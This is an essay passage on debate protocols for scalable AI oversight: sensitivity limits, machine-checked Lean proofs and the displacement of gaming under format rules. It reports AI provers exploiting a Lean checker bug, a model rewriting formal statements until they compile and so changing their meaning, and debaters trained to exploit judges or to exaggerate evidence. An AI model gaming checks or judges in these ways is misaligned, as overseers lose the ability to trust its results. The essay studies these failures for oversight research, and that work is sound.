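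1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses if these answers, combined under the agreed rule, do not give the conclusion she is defending.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the figure exceeds a fixed limit, ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the calculation in step 3. The debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
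5. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches that judgment.

Suppose a claim about a statistical method counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of catching a false claim. If she had said 50, being wrong about a single paper could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find that paper.

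| Papers Alice counts as support | False ones needed to reverse the majority | Chance that one random check finds a false one, if she is lying about the majority | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | At least 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | At least 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | At least 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | At least 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | At least 51% | 2.0 |

Sensitivity here means fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. When Alice counts 66 papers as support, each gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

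Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers together weigh at least 1, so his chance of picking one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. He has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims but doesn't have to know which of them are false, so Alice gains nothing by making them too hard for him to judge.

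With a limit of 4 and three levels, Bob follows a trail of false answers all the way down with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, so one debate may catch a lie as little as 1.6 percent of the time. At that rate, the judge would need about 190 debates to catch it with 95 percent probability, and about 290 for 99 percent. Each debate ends in one human judgment, so even 290 debates take far fewer judgments than checking every sub-claim at the bottom of the full argument. If every split has 99 sub-claims, there are 99^3 = 970,299 of them.

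The guarantee is also stronger than in prover-estimator debate, because it holds for each question separately and honesty is a dominant strategy. That should make training easier. In the example with 99 papers, ordinary software could play Bob.

Under a similar condition, a protocol may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove that a judge can question a single AI system if the result would stay the same even when a small share of the human answers were wrong. Their method needs the whole computation laid out in advance, whereas Alice can decide on each split as the debate proceeds.

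### Why the search cannot be much cheaper

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the number of human judgments the search needs. If every split in a three-level argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, then being right with 95 percent probability, whatever the human judgments are, requires consulting at least 58 of them (0.9 × 64, rounded up).

The proof starts with a checker who consults fewer sub-claims. Because the argument is sensitive, it contains a set of bottom-level sub-claims that the checker seldom looks at but that would reverse the conclusion if their answers changed. If the human judgments change only on that set, the checker usually sees the same answers as before and gives the same verdict, even though the correct conclusion is now the opposite.

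The bound holds even if the checker can see Alice's full argument and has an honest Bob to help. It counts the human judgments that Bob predicts for himself as well as those the judge asks for, so doubly-efficient debate does not contradict it. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge may need only one judgment, but Bob has to go through every step.

The result treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn how a person would answer a question is to ask. It also assumes that all the bottom-level questions are different. Complexity theory offers much stronger methods when a verifier can inspect a computation's program, but using them here would require something like reading the code of human judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether partly relaxing the black-box assumption would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's computing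 power.

### True claims that lose

If 60 of the 99 papers support the claim, it is true under the majority rule. But an honest split then has a sensitivity of 5.5, so Alice loses under a limit of 4. The limit in effect replaces the majority rule with a two-thirds rule. Raising the limit to 50 would admit every true majority, but it would increase the search effort over three levels from 64 to 125,000.

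A loss for Alice therefore shows only that she did not make a stable enough argument, and her answer may still be right. Buhl and colleagues expect prover-estimator debate to return no answer where stability fails. They consider this safe, but say the protocol would not be very useful if it returned no answer on a large fraction of the relevant questions.

As written, the newer protocol gives Alice no option to decline a question, which could reward exaggeration. In a debate with one level, where Bob's choice goes straight to the judge, an honest Alice with 60 supporting papers always loses. If she claims 66, only six of her answers are false, and she wins 91 percent of single debates. Repeating the debate 17 times would catch a lie about the majority with 99 percent probability, but this exaggeration would go undetected in all 17 about 20 percent of the time. Alice would then be rewarded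 for a false account of the evidence, even though the verdict would be right. The theorem allows this because it guarantees an honest Alice a win only if she has a split within the limit. A small reward for declining might remove the temptation to exaggerate.

Li and colleagues defend the limit by saying that people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and collapses if one judgment is wrong. This reasoning is persuasive for a literature review but less so for a contract or a computer program, where one small mistake can matter and the answer may still be correct.

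The limit on sensitivity also works only if depth is limited too. A claim that needs both of its two sub-claims to be true has a sensitivity of 2, which is within a limit of 4. Ten levels of such splits produce 1,024 statements, and possibly only one is false, as in the obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano built from formal logic. Bob then reaches the false one in as few as one debate in 1,024, which is no better than picking a statement at random. With three levels and a limit of 4, an argument in which every step must hold can have at most 64 steps at the bottom, so the judge could read them all.

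### Whether the sub-claims support the claim

The theorems assume that correct answers to the sub-claims give the correct answer to the claim. Somebody has to check this at each split, and the figure of 64 does not include that work. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify it, and a debater who proposes a split that fails the check loses. For the 99 papers, the check includes whether a majority of the literature settles the question, and whether these papers are the whole literature or a selection that favors Alice.

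Whether the papers are independent also matters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that a debater can make an unstable argument stable by supporting each human judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The protocol cannot test that independence, so the judge has to establish it another way.

A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, calculates the effect of the judge getting this wrong. Suppose each of 21 pieces of evidence has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in 700,000 times. If they all rely on one flawed dataset and fail together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and more evidence from the same source does not help. Checking the pieces one at a time would not reveal the difference, since each has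 the same error rate in both cases. According to the post, no specialist had checked the analysis, but this part is simple arithmetic.

The judge's mistakes are another problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as the definition of what is correct, although a person may carry out a check wrongly. If the judge makes a random slip in 1 percent of debates, an honest Alice has about a 95 percent chance of losing at least one debate out of 290. The designer would have to allow for some losses, but a dishonest Alice may lose only 1.6 percent of her debates, so telling the two apart would take many more debates.

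### How common stable arguments are

Nobody has measured how many important questions have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work does not resolve this. Chen and colleagues consider a similar condition natural where people supply the judgments, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every judgment being right would not mean much. They suggest creating the necessary redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people, though this would not remove an error that everyone shares.

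Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with an example that shows the difficulty, an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. They take it from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which uses contracts partly because misplaced commas in legal texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If one comma can decide whether a contract is acceptable, the conclusion that it is acceptable is extremely sensitive. Software can be as fragile, but overlapping tests may provide some redundancy, since one test may catch a bug that another misses.

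Barnes was sceptical of the 2025 protocol in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She read it as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The current definition lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level, so it allows short arguments of this kind. Long ones remain impractical unless a computer can check them.

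She also wrote that the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem. Some honest arguments are long and fragile, but the debaters understand them well enough to tell quickly which part would contain any flaw. A better protocol would accept these arguments and still reject those whose flaws nobody can locate. But she thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments could have made their arguments more stable by using more independent lines of evidence.

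The experiments so far do not settle the matter. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a related protocol, but only on 50 images selected to meet its stability condition.

Guan and Hou tried and failed to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play honestly in debates on questions about long passages. In a sample debate, the sub-claims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 percent. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou call the failure structural, but acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they had no measure of obfuscation. Their results show that small models struggle to split claims sensibly at all, but are weak evidence about whether stable splits exist.

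Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute, commenting on the same post, suggested a more direct test. The debaters would see a textbook's proof, and the judge would have to decide, without seeing it, whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a valid but different proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what mathematicians find natural or clear. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

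## Arguments written as machine-checked proofs

The protocols for sub-claims work badly for a long argument in which every step must hold, but a computer can check every step if the debater writes the argument in a language with exact rules, such as Lean. Both mathematicians and AI systems write proofs in Lean. Requiring Lean would be about as strict as a format rule can be, since a debater could not skip a step or leave one vague.

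### What the checker verifies

1. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement, built from definitions in Lean.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof.
3. Lean expands the proof into small steps, each of which applies a fixed rule to axioms, definitions or earlier results.
4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails.
5. Another command lists the axioms behind the proof, so a reader can see whether the prover has simply assumed the conclusion.

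Machine checking defeats the obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano built from formal logic, which has one false statement among 1,024. The kernel requires a proof of every statement, and Alice cannot prove the false one. In the debate about RSA-2048, Bob could use Lean to write his proof that the number is not prime. Alice could then no longer reply that his proof might contain an error she can't find.

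The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from introductory analysis. A continuous function on an interval that includes its endpoints has a maximum, so there is a point x such that f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y. Swapping the order of x and y gives a different statement, that for every y there is a point x such that f(x) ≥ f(y). This is true of any function, because x can be y, so the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it.

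A mistake can also make a statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which Lean counts as a natural number. Nobody can prove this version because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In a debate, an honest debater would lose if a true claim were written as a false statement, and a dishonest one could win if the statement were too weak.

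### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

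The communities worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on his blog, Xena, eight days earlier. The first was whether the formal statement was right. The statement, a few lines from Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before there was a proof it could have been tailored to. They had also proved a classic theorem about primes in the same project, which would have been a good test of the definitions.

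Buzzard's second question was whether the code compiles, and dozens of people confirmed that it does. The third was whether it proves the intended statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, or redefine the natural numbers so that a statement only looks familiar. Volunteers therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that imported nothing from Alpöge's code. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement was identical to the theorem he had proved.

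A bug in the kernel was still possible. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers had dealt with several in August. The communities ran several other checkers, written in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute hidden code. One of these checkers, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

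Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long, down from 17 million. Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that its theorem statements were identical to the original's and that six kernels accepted it. The shorter version is easier to study, but it does not make the theorem more certain.

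Certainty that the proof was correct did not bring an understanding of it. Rubinstein's own 265-page draft guide to the proof still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. A judge in a formal debate could likewise know that an answer is right without learning why.

Prose proofs by AI systems deserve much less trust than machine-checked ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project that graded 200 AI-generated solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found only 6.5 percent "meaningfully correct".

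### How often formal statements are wrong

The Riemann hypothesis had a short, famous and well-vetted statement. Most claims have no formal statement until someone writes one, and even specialists make mistakes when they do. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed each one and then had AI models audit the results. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. It also found that another 7 theorems were false as printed, usually because the paper had left out a trivial assumption.

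*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean first checked whether each translation compiled, meaning that it was well formed. AI judges then compared the translations with the original statements for meaning, and the researchers checked how many of the rejected translations were really wrong.

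| System | Compiled | Judged faithful | Wrong translations confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

People using tools confirmed GPT-5.2's errors, while AI reviewers that miss about one error in six identified the other models' errors. Nobody reviewed the GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translations that the judge had accepted, so these models' true error rates may be higher. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the newer models are clearly much better at this task.

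The large error rate of GPT-5.2 with tools is a case of displacement. When the model was given Lean's error messages and could retry, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number of those that failed the test of meaning rose from 9 to 76. The model kept rewriting statements until they compiled, and some of the rewrites changed their meaning.

*LeanSide* (2026) found the same problem in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2 percent of 1,038 correct steps, but for 18 percent of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system had silently corrected it to make the step compile. If a debate used such a translator, the judge could see a false step marked as verified. To prevent this, debaters would have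 to write the Lean themselves and lose if it failed to compile.

It also matters whether a mistaken formal statement is weaker than the intended claim, because a proof of it might then not establish that claim. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large public collection of research problems in Lean, reports an audit of 100 statements that found at least 14 unfaithful to the original problem. Seven were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty, 4 were impossible to prove, and only 3 were weaker than intended. But the people who wrote these statements were trying to get them right, while a dishonest debater would look for a weak version on purpose.

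### Proofs of the wrong thing

AI provers already turn up many weak statements. Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover, AlphaProof, on the collection in *Formal Conjectures*, and people who check the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand mainly find badly written statements. *h1* (2026) reports that an AI prover settled two listed conjectures only after their formal statements had been corrected.

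*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five problem collections used to test AI provers, about 10,000 problems in all. It found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, although the same defect could appear in more than one version. One problem had contradictory conditions, which made its proof trivial because anything follows from a contradiction.

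Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI model, that exploited a bug in Lean. A command that searches for useful results could report success even though Lean's kernel had never checked the theorem in the normal way. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any loophole that raises their reward.

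Breitner (2026), who developed con-leche, is less worried. He writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Both observations can be right, because training can reward a loophole that the model found by accident. Debate designers have more reason to share the first concern, since their debaters would train against the checker for a long time.

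A debater could also prove a true theorem and let the judge mistake it for the one in dispute. Of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. For example, the code for a paper on a conjecture open since 1960 covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

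### Formal proof inside a debate

The simplest protection is to fix the formal statement before the debate starts, so that Alice cannot choose the version that is easiest to prove. Mathematicians have used the collection in *Formal Conjectures* this way, confirming two major results against statements that were already public. One of these results was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

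If no formal statement exists, Alice could propose one and Bob could attack it without reading her proof. He would look for a case in which the formal statement and the original question give different answers, and prove in Lean what happens there. Suppose Alice uses the swapped version of the theorem about maxima. Bob takes the function f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has no maximum because there is always a larger number below 1. He proves that her formula holds for this function too, so it cannot mean "has a maximum". The judge can follow that objection without being able to follow the proof.

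Browning and colleagues similarly asked their AI auditors to test special cases and look for easy proofs or disproofs. A prover that reviews its own work may be less reliable. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that passed several rounds of review by the AI system trying to prove them, before a person found counterexamples.

In this kind of debate the judge has to examine only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof but can still be long. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills more than ten thousand pages. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the success of the proof was the best evidence that the definitions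 were right. That is reasonable for errors that would make the theorem false, but less so for errors that would make it easier to prove.

People also don't always agree on what a statement means. In one of the audits by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of expert reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 percent of translations. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 translations under a stricter standard and reclassified 56 from faithful to unfaithful. Automatic checks can help, but the one in *Sage* (2026) matched the majority of human reviewers on only 71 percent of 45 deliberately difficult cases.

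Lean could also check part of an argument. Alice could enter her sub-claims as assumptions and prove that the conclusion follows from them. People would then judge only the sub-claims. Without such a proof, the protocols for stable arguments need a person to confirm each inference from sub-claims to conclusion.

### Questions without a formal statement

Machine-checked proof is still out of reach for some mathematics. Browning and colleagues looked at 207 papers from a leading journal and judged that only 40 had main theorems they could state directly with Mathlib's existing definitions. For 30 others, writing the missing definitions would be a major research project. More theorems should become possible to state as the library grows.

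Proofs about empirical questions need assumptions about the data, because the axioms of mathematics don't determine what happened in an experiment. In a debate about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice could prove that the average effect in 40 trials is positive, but she would have to enter the figures from the trial reports as assumptions. The kernel cannot check whether the researchers measured learning properly or left out the students who dropped out, so it would accept a valid proof even if the figures were false.

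Moral questions have the same gap between what a proof can establish and what the judge needs to know. A hospital might ask whether to give a scarce treatment to its youngest patients first. A debater could prove that this policy saves the most years of life under stated survival rates, but not that years of life are the right thing to count. Many practical questions are partly formal. For instance, a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything its users need.

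For these questions, a formal proof can list every assumption behind a conclusion and rule out mistakes in the reasoning that connects them. The debaters would still have to argue about the assumptions in ordinary language.

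## When a format rule moves complexity elsewhere

Every format rule leaves some choices to the debater. Even a rule requiring machine-checked proofs lets the debater choose the assumptions. Pension funds in Mexico and fund companies in India used similar freedom under their own rules to charge more in ways that customers overlooked. US card issuers apparently did not, at least in the first two years after the CARD Act limited their fees. Two results from economics help explain the difference.

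### Paying for what is easy to measure

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to remodel her kitchen. She can put a completion date in the contract, but she cannot write down how careful or helpful he should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that she may do best to pay a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing on time. Their argument has four steps:

1. The builder doesn't mind working up to a point, say 40 hours a week. Up to that point he will divide his time between speed and care as she asks.
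2. A bonus for speed changes this. An hour of hurrying is no more tiring than an hour of careful work, and only hurrying earns the bonus.
3. He therefore spends all his time on speed, however small the bonus is.
4. A kitchen built with no care at all is worth nothing to her, so the bonus has made her worse off.

The result is this stark because the model assumes that any time the builder spends on speed is time taken from care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. A bonus for test scores can improve the teaching of both basic and harder skills if teaching the basic ones makes the harder ones easier to teach, but if the two compete for the same effort, the bonus draws teachers away from whatever the test leaves out.

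A debater's reward in training is based on the verdict, so training strengthens only the behavior that influences the verdict. A fixed reward would not help, because a debater that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe another remedy that debate designers can use. An employer who cannot measure good work can forbid the activities that compete with it. For example, a firm might pay its salespeople a fixed salary and ban them from selling other companies' products during working hours. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues placed on critiques was a ban of this kind. It removed the easiest way of winning without a good critique, though it did not reward good ones. A ban may shift effort to another distraction instead of the intended work, and their critic did turn partly to nitpicking and emphatic language.

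Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. When Kenton and colleagues made the proposer write in numbered steps, it became less accurate, perhaps because formatting took effort away from the mathematics. A second model could do the formatting instead, but a translator can silently fix the errors that the format should reveal, as one did when putting students' proofs into Lean.

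### When a limit frees the buyer's attention

*Browsing versus Studying* gives a reason to expect the opposite, that a rule on one part of a product improves the rest. Suppose a phone contract costs £20 to supply and is worth £50 to a shopper. Its price is a headline fee plus a charge in the small print. The shopper sees one firm's headline fee and then has time either to study that firm's small print or to browse by looking at a rival's headline fee.

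| Rule | What the shopper does | Total price |
|---|---|---|
| None | Studies the small print, because the charge there could be any amount | £50 |
| Additional charge capped at £10 | Browses, because the worst case is the headline fee plus £10 | £20 |
| Total price capped at £40 | Studies, because a £15 headline fee could hide a £25 charge | £40 |

With the cap on the additional charge, firms compete on the headline fee until it falls to £10 and the total equals their cost. The cap works even if firms previously charged only £5 in the small print. They then raise that charge to £10, but the headline fee falls by more than £5. Critics often take the higher charge as proof that a cap has backfired. A cap on the total price does not make competition lower the total in this way, because a firm can offset any cut in its headline fee with a higher charge in the small print.

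The model exaggerates the benefit, because it implies that even a very high cap would bring perfect competition, which the paper itself calls unrealistic. If the cap were £30 and firms could not charge a headline fee below zero, the shopper would pay at least £30 for a contract that costs the firm £20 to provide. In a version where careful customers can avoid the additional charge, only a strict cap works reliably. The paper reports no direct evidence that buyers trade off studying against browsing. Buyers in Massachusetts gave more attention to insurance plans' financial features after the state standardized them, as the model predicts, but the evidence on how insurers responded is unclear.

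The model also suggests that a plain product can serve the same purpose as a cap. If every firm must sell a version with no additional charge, and a shopper can refuse extras without reading about them, she can ignore the small print and compare headline fees. Chile's standard loan contract came close to this, since banks had to show it to every eligible borrower.

The benefit of one rule may depend on how many others exist. *Consumer Protection in Economies with Limited Attention* (Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi, 2025) extends the model to several markets. Suppose a shopper faces ten markets and can make four checks in total. With no regulation, she can safely buy in only four markets, at the monopoly price. Regulating six markets lets her buy safely in all ten, but she still pays monopoly prices because she has no checks left for comparing firms. Regulating a seventh leaves her one spare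 check. She could use it in any of the seven regulated markets, so firms in all seven cut their prices to cost. Once an eighth is regulated, the two unregulated markets become competitive as well.

A judge with limited attention may be in a similar position. A rule against one trick might achieve little while the judge is still guarding against five others. The last of several rules might then leave the judge enough attention to check anything suspicious, so debaters would have less reason to try tricks. If this conjecture is right, experiments that test one rule at a time will undervalue the rules.

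### Four conditions for displacement

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result concerns the effort of the person doing the work, and *Browsing versus Studying* concerns the attention of the person buying it. A format rule affects both. Sellers put more effort into the parts that the rule leaves free, and buyers have more attention to spend on those same parts. Displacement does the most harm when sellers' effort goes where buyers do not look. That is likely under four conditions:

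1. **The rule leaves relevant parts free.** If the free parts do not affect the buyer's cost or the judge's verdict, a seller or debater has nothing to gain from changing them.
2. **Sellers or debaters can change those parts cheaply.** A pension fund can swap one fee for another once a year, while an insurer needs longer to renegotiate its hospital contracts.
3. **Buyers or judges rely on the fixed part.** Mexican funds gained little from the index until the regulator made workers notice it.
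4. **The fixed part measures the true cost badly.** If the index had matched each worker's own costs, a fund could have improved its rank only by becoming cheaper for her.

The second condition is easier to meet in debate than it may seem. Kenton and colleagues compared the rewards models earned on training problems with those they earned on new ones. The gap was much smaller when a judge gave the reward than when the reward was based on the correct answers. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. A debater that has learned a trick can then reuse it with little extra effort.

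The third and fourth conditions cause harm only when both hold. In the phone example, the shopper relies heavily on the headline fee, but the cap has made that fee a good guide to the total.

The table applies the conditions to the main consumer and debate rules. It also includes the judge's score, which is part of a debate protocol but not a format rule.

| Rule | Parts left free | Cheap to change? | Do buyers or judges rely on the fixed part? | Is it a poor measure? | Displacement so far |
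|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schumer box | Fees outside the table, later rate rises | Yes | Some do | Partly | Likely but unproven |
| Mexican pension index | Mix of two fees | Yes | Yes | Yes, for many workers | Yes |
| CARD Act fee limits | Rates on new accounts, new fees | Yes | No | Not a measure | None found by 2011 |
| India's 2006 entry-fee rule | Type of fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain's four-tariff limit | Prices, choice of tariffs | Yes | Few do | Yes | Unclear |
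| Massachusetts plan designs | Hospital networks | Slowly | Yes | Partly | Not measured |
| Checked quotations | Choice of quotation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely in one-sided advice |
| Word limit on critiques | Tone, minor complaints | Yes | No | Not a measure | Some, rarely successful |
| Judge's score, no critic | Anything that sways the judge | Yes | Yes | Yes, once exploited | Yes |
| Structured sub-claims and cross-examination | Choice of sub-claims | With some work | Yes | Yes, if nobody can find the flaw | Reported but not counted |
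| Sensitivity limit | Choice of evidence | Depends on the topic | Yes | Yes, if the evidence shares a source | Untested |
| Machine-checked proof | Formal statement | Yes, unless fixed first | Yes | Yes, if the statement is wrong | In translation, not yet in debate |

The two consumer rules that meet all four conditions, in Mexico and India, are also the two clearest cases of displacement. This is weaker evidence for the conditions than it appears, because the conditions were drawn from the same cases. The entries for debate rules are a better test because most are still predictions.

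The US cap on debit card fees shows that displacement can happen without the third condition. Customers did not rely on interchange fees, yet banks recovered part of the lost income by openly raising account fees. Debaters have no income to replace, so a designer of debate formats can concentrate on hidden displacement.

### How well the rules match

A checked quotation, like a disclosure box, guarantees that a true statement appears in a recognizable form, but the reader may need a different statement more. A disclosure box is stricter in that the law specifies which terms go in it, whereas the debater chooses what to quote. Designers could narrow this difference by having the software show the sentences before and after each quotation. In the invented story about the burned map, the judge would then also see "She was lying," but this would not help if the contradicting sentence came ten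 pages later.

Selective quotation should do less harm in a debate than in a sales pitch, because the opposing debater gains by quoting the sentence that was left out. But that debater must still find the sentence, and in the debates run by Khan and colleagues, human judges usually erred because the honest debater quoted poorly. Practice may help debaters quote better. This could explain why training the debaters made judges more accurate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, though better arguments could also explain it.

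A judge's score resembles an official index because both reduce something complicated to one number that somebody's reward depends on. Mexican funds could read the index formula and adjust their fees to it, whereas a debater can learn the judge's formula only by trial and error. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, its score rose while its accuracy fell, much as some Mexican workers' costs rose while the published index improved.

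Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side and rewarding the one it preferred. The proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, so competing for its preference rewarded other qualities. Consumer regulators often hope that comparison will have the opposite effect and make shoppers more demanding.

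The score stops resembling the index once a critic joins the debate. A rival pension fund had no reason to attack the index, since it could profit from the same faulty weights. The critic earns whatever the proposer loses, so it has a reason to attack a score that is too high. But it also gains by lowering a score that is already right, which is why the critic needed a word limit. Opposed incentives protect the judge only if neither debater is much better than the other at exploiting the judge's mistakes.

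A sensitivity limit resembles a product restriction because it bans some arguments instead of describing them to the judge. It is closest to the cap on additional charges in *Browsing versus Studying*, which lets a shopper safely skip the small print by limiting how much a firm can hide there. A sensitivity limit similarly restricts how much can depend on a few hidden errors, so the judge can safely skip most of the argument. With a limit of 4, one random check of a false claim's supporting evidence finds an error at least a quarter of the time.

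A limit on an argument's total length is more like the cap on the total price. Suppose a designer allows 20 steps, and a debater writes a 20-step argument in which every step must hold but one is false. The argument obeys the rule, but one random check finds the false step only 5 percent of the time, so the judge still has to read everything.

The debate rule is stronger here than its consumer counterpart because the opponent has an incentive to enforce it. Regulators need inspectors to find illegal contracts, but Bob can calculate whether Alice's argument is too sensitive, and he wins at once if he shows that it is. His incentive helps little with faults that the rules give him no way to raise. If Alice's 99 papers all rely on the same flawed dataset, Bob would gain by pointing this out, but the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves it to the judge to notice the shared flaw.

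### Measuring displacement in a debate

The displacement share, D, can use wrong verdicts in place of money:

D = wrong verdicts caused by new tricks / wrong verdicts prevented by the rule

Suppose judges reach 30 wrong verdicts in 100 debates. A new rule stops a common trick and prevents 20 of those wrong verdicts, which leaves 10. The debaters then train under the rule and learn new tricks that cause 12 wrong verdicts, so the total rises to 22. D, the number of new wrong verdicts divided by the number prevented, is 12/20, or 0.6. The rule still helps, but the net reduction is 8 wrong verdicts instead of 20.

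The figure of 0.6 could arise in different ways that call for different responses. For example, a new trick might be available in 15 of the 20 debates and fool the judge in 12 of those 15, so D = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The designer could then look for a rule that makes the trick available less often, or train the judge to recognize it.

If the new tricks caused more than 20 wrong verdicts, D would be above 1 and the rule would have made matters worse. D could also be negative. Wrong verdicts might fall from 10 to 6 during training, making D −0.2, if the rule gave the judge more time to examine the rest of the argument or the honest debater learned to use the format well.

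A test on fixed models measures only the first stage, so it would count the 20 wrong verdicts that the rule prevents but miss the 12 that follow. The laboratory tests of key-facts sheets had the same limitation. Telling a fixed model to deceive the judge does not solve the problem, because the model has not learned what works against that judge. Picking the most persuasive of many attempts is a closer approximation, but it cannot find a trick that the model would almost never produce without training.

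Testing with fixed models can also make a useful rule look useless. In the phone example, a £10 cap changes nothing on the first day if firms are charging £5 in the small print. Prices fall only after shoppers and firms adjust. Similarly, a sensitivity limit may have no effect on today's debaters if their arguments already satisfy it, but it could stop trained debaters from learning to write fragile ones. D has no value here because the rule prevents no wrong verdicts at first. The designer should instead compare the totals after training with and without the rule. Elasky and colleagues recognize this limit of their fixed-model test and leave open whether rebuttals matter in training.

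### An experiment

Measuring D requires debaters that train both with and without the rule. One design would work as follows:

1. Choose questions that have known answers but that the judge finds difficult. Include some whose answers are hard to express in the required format.
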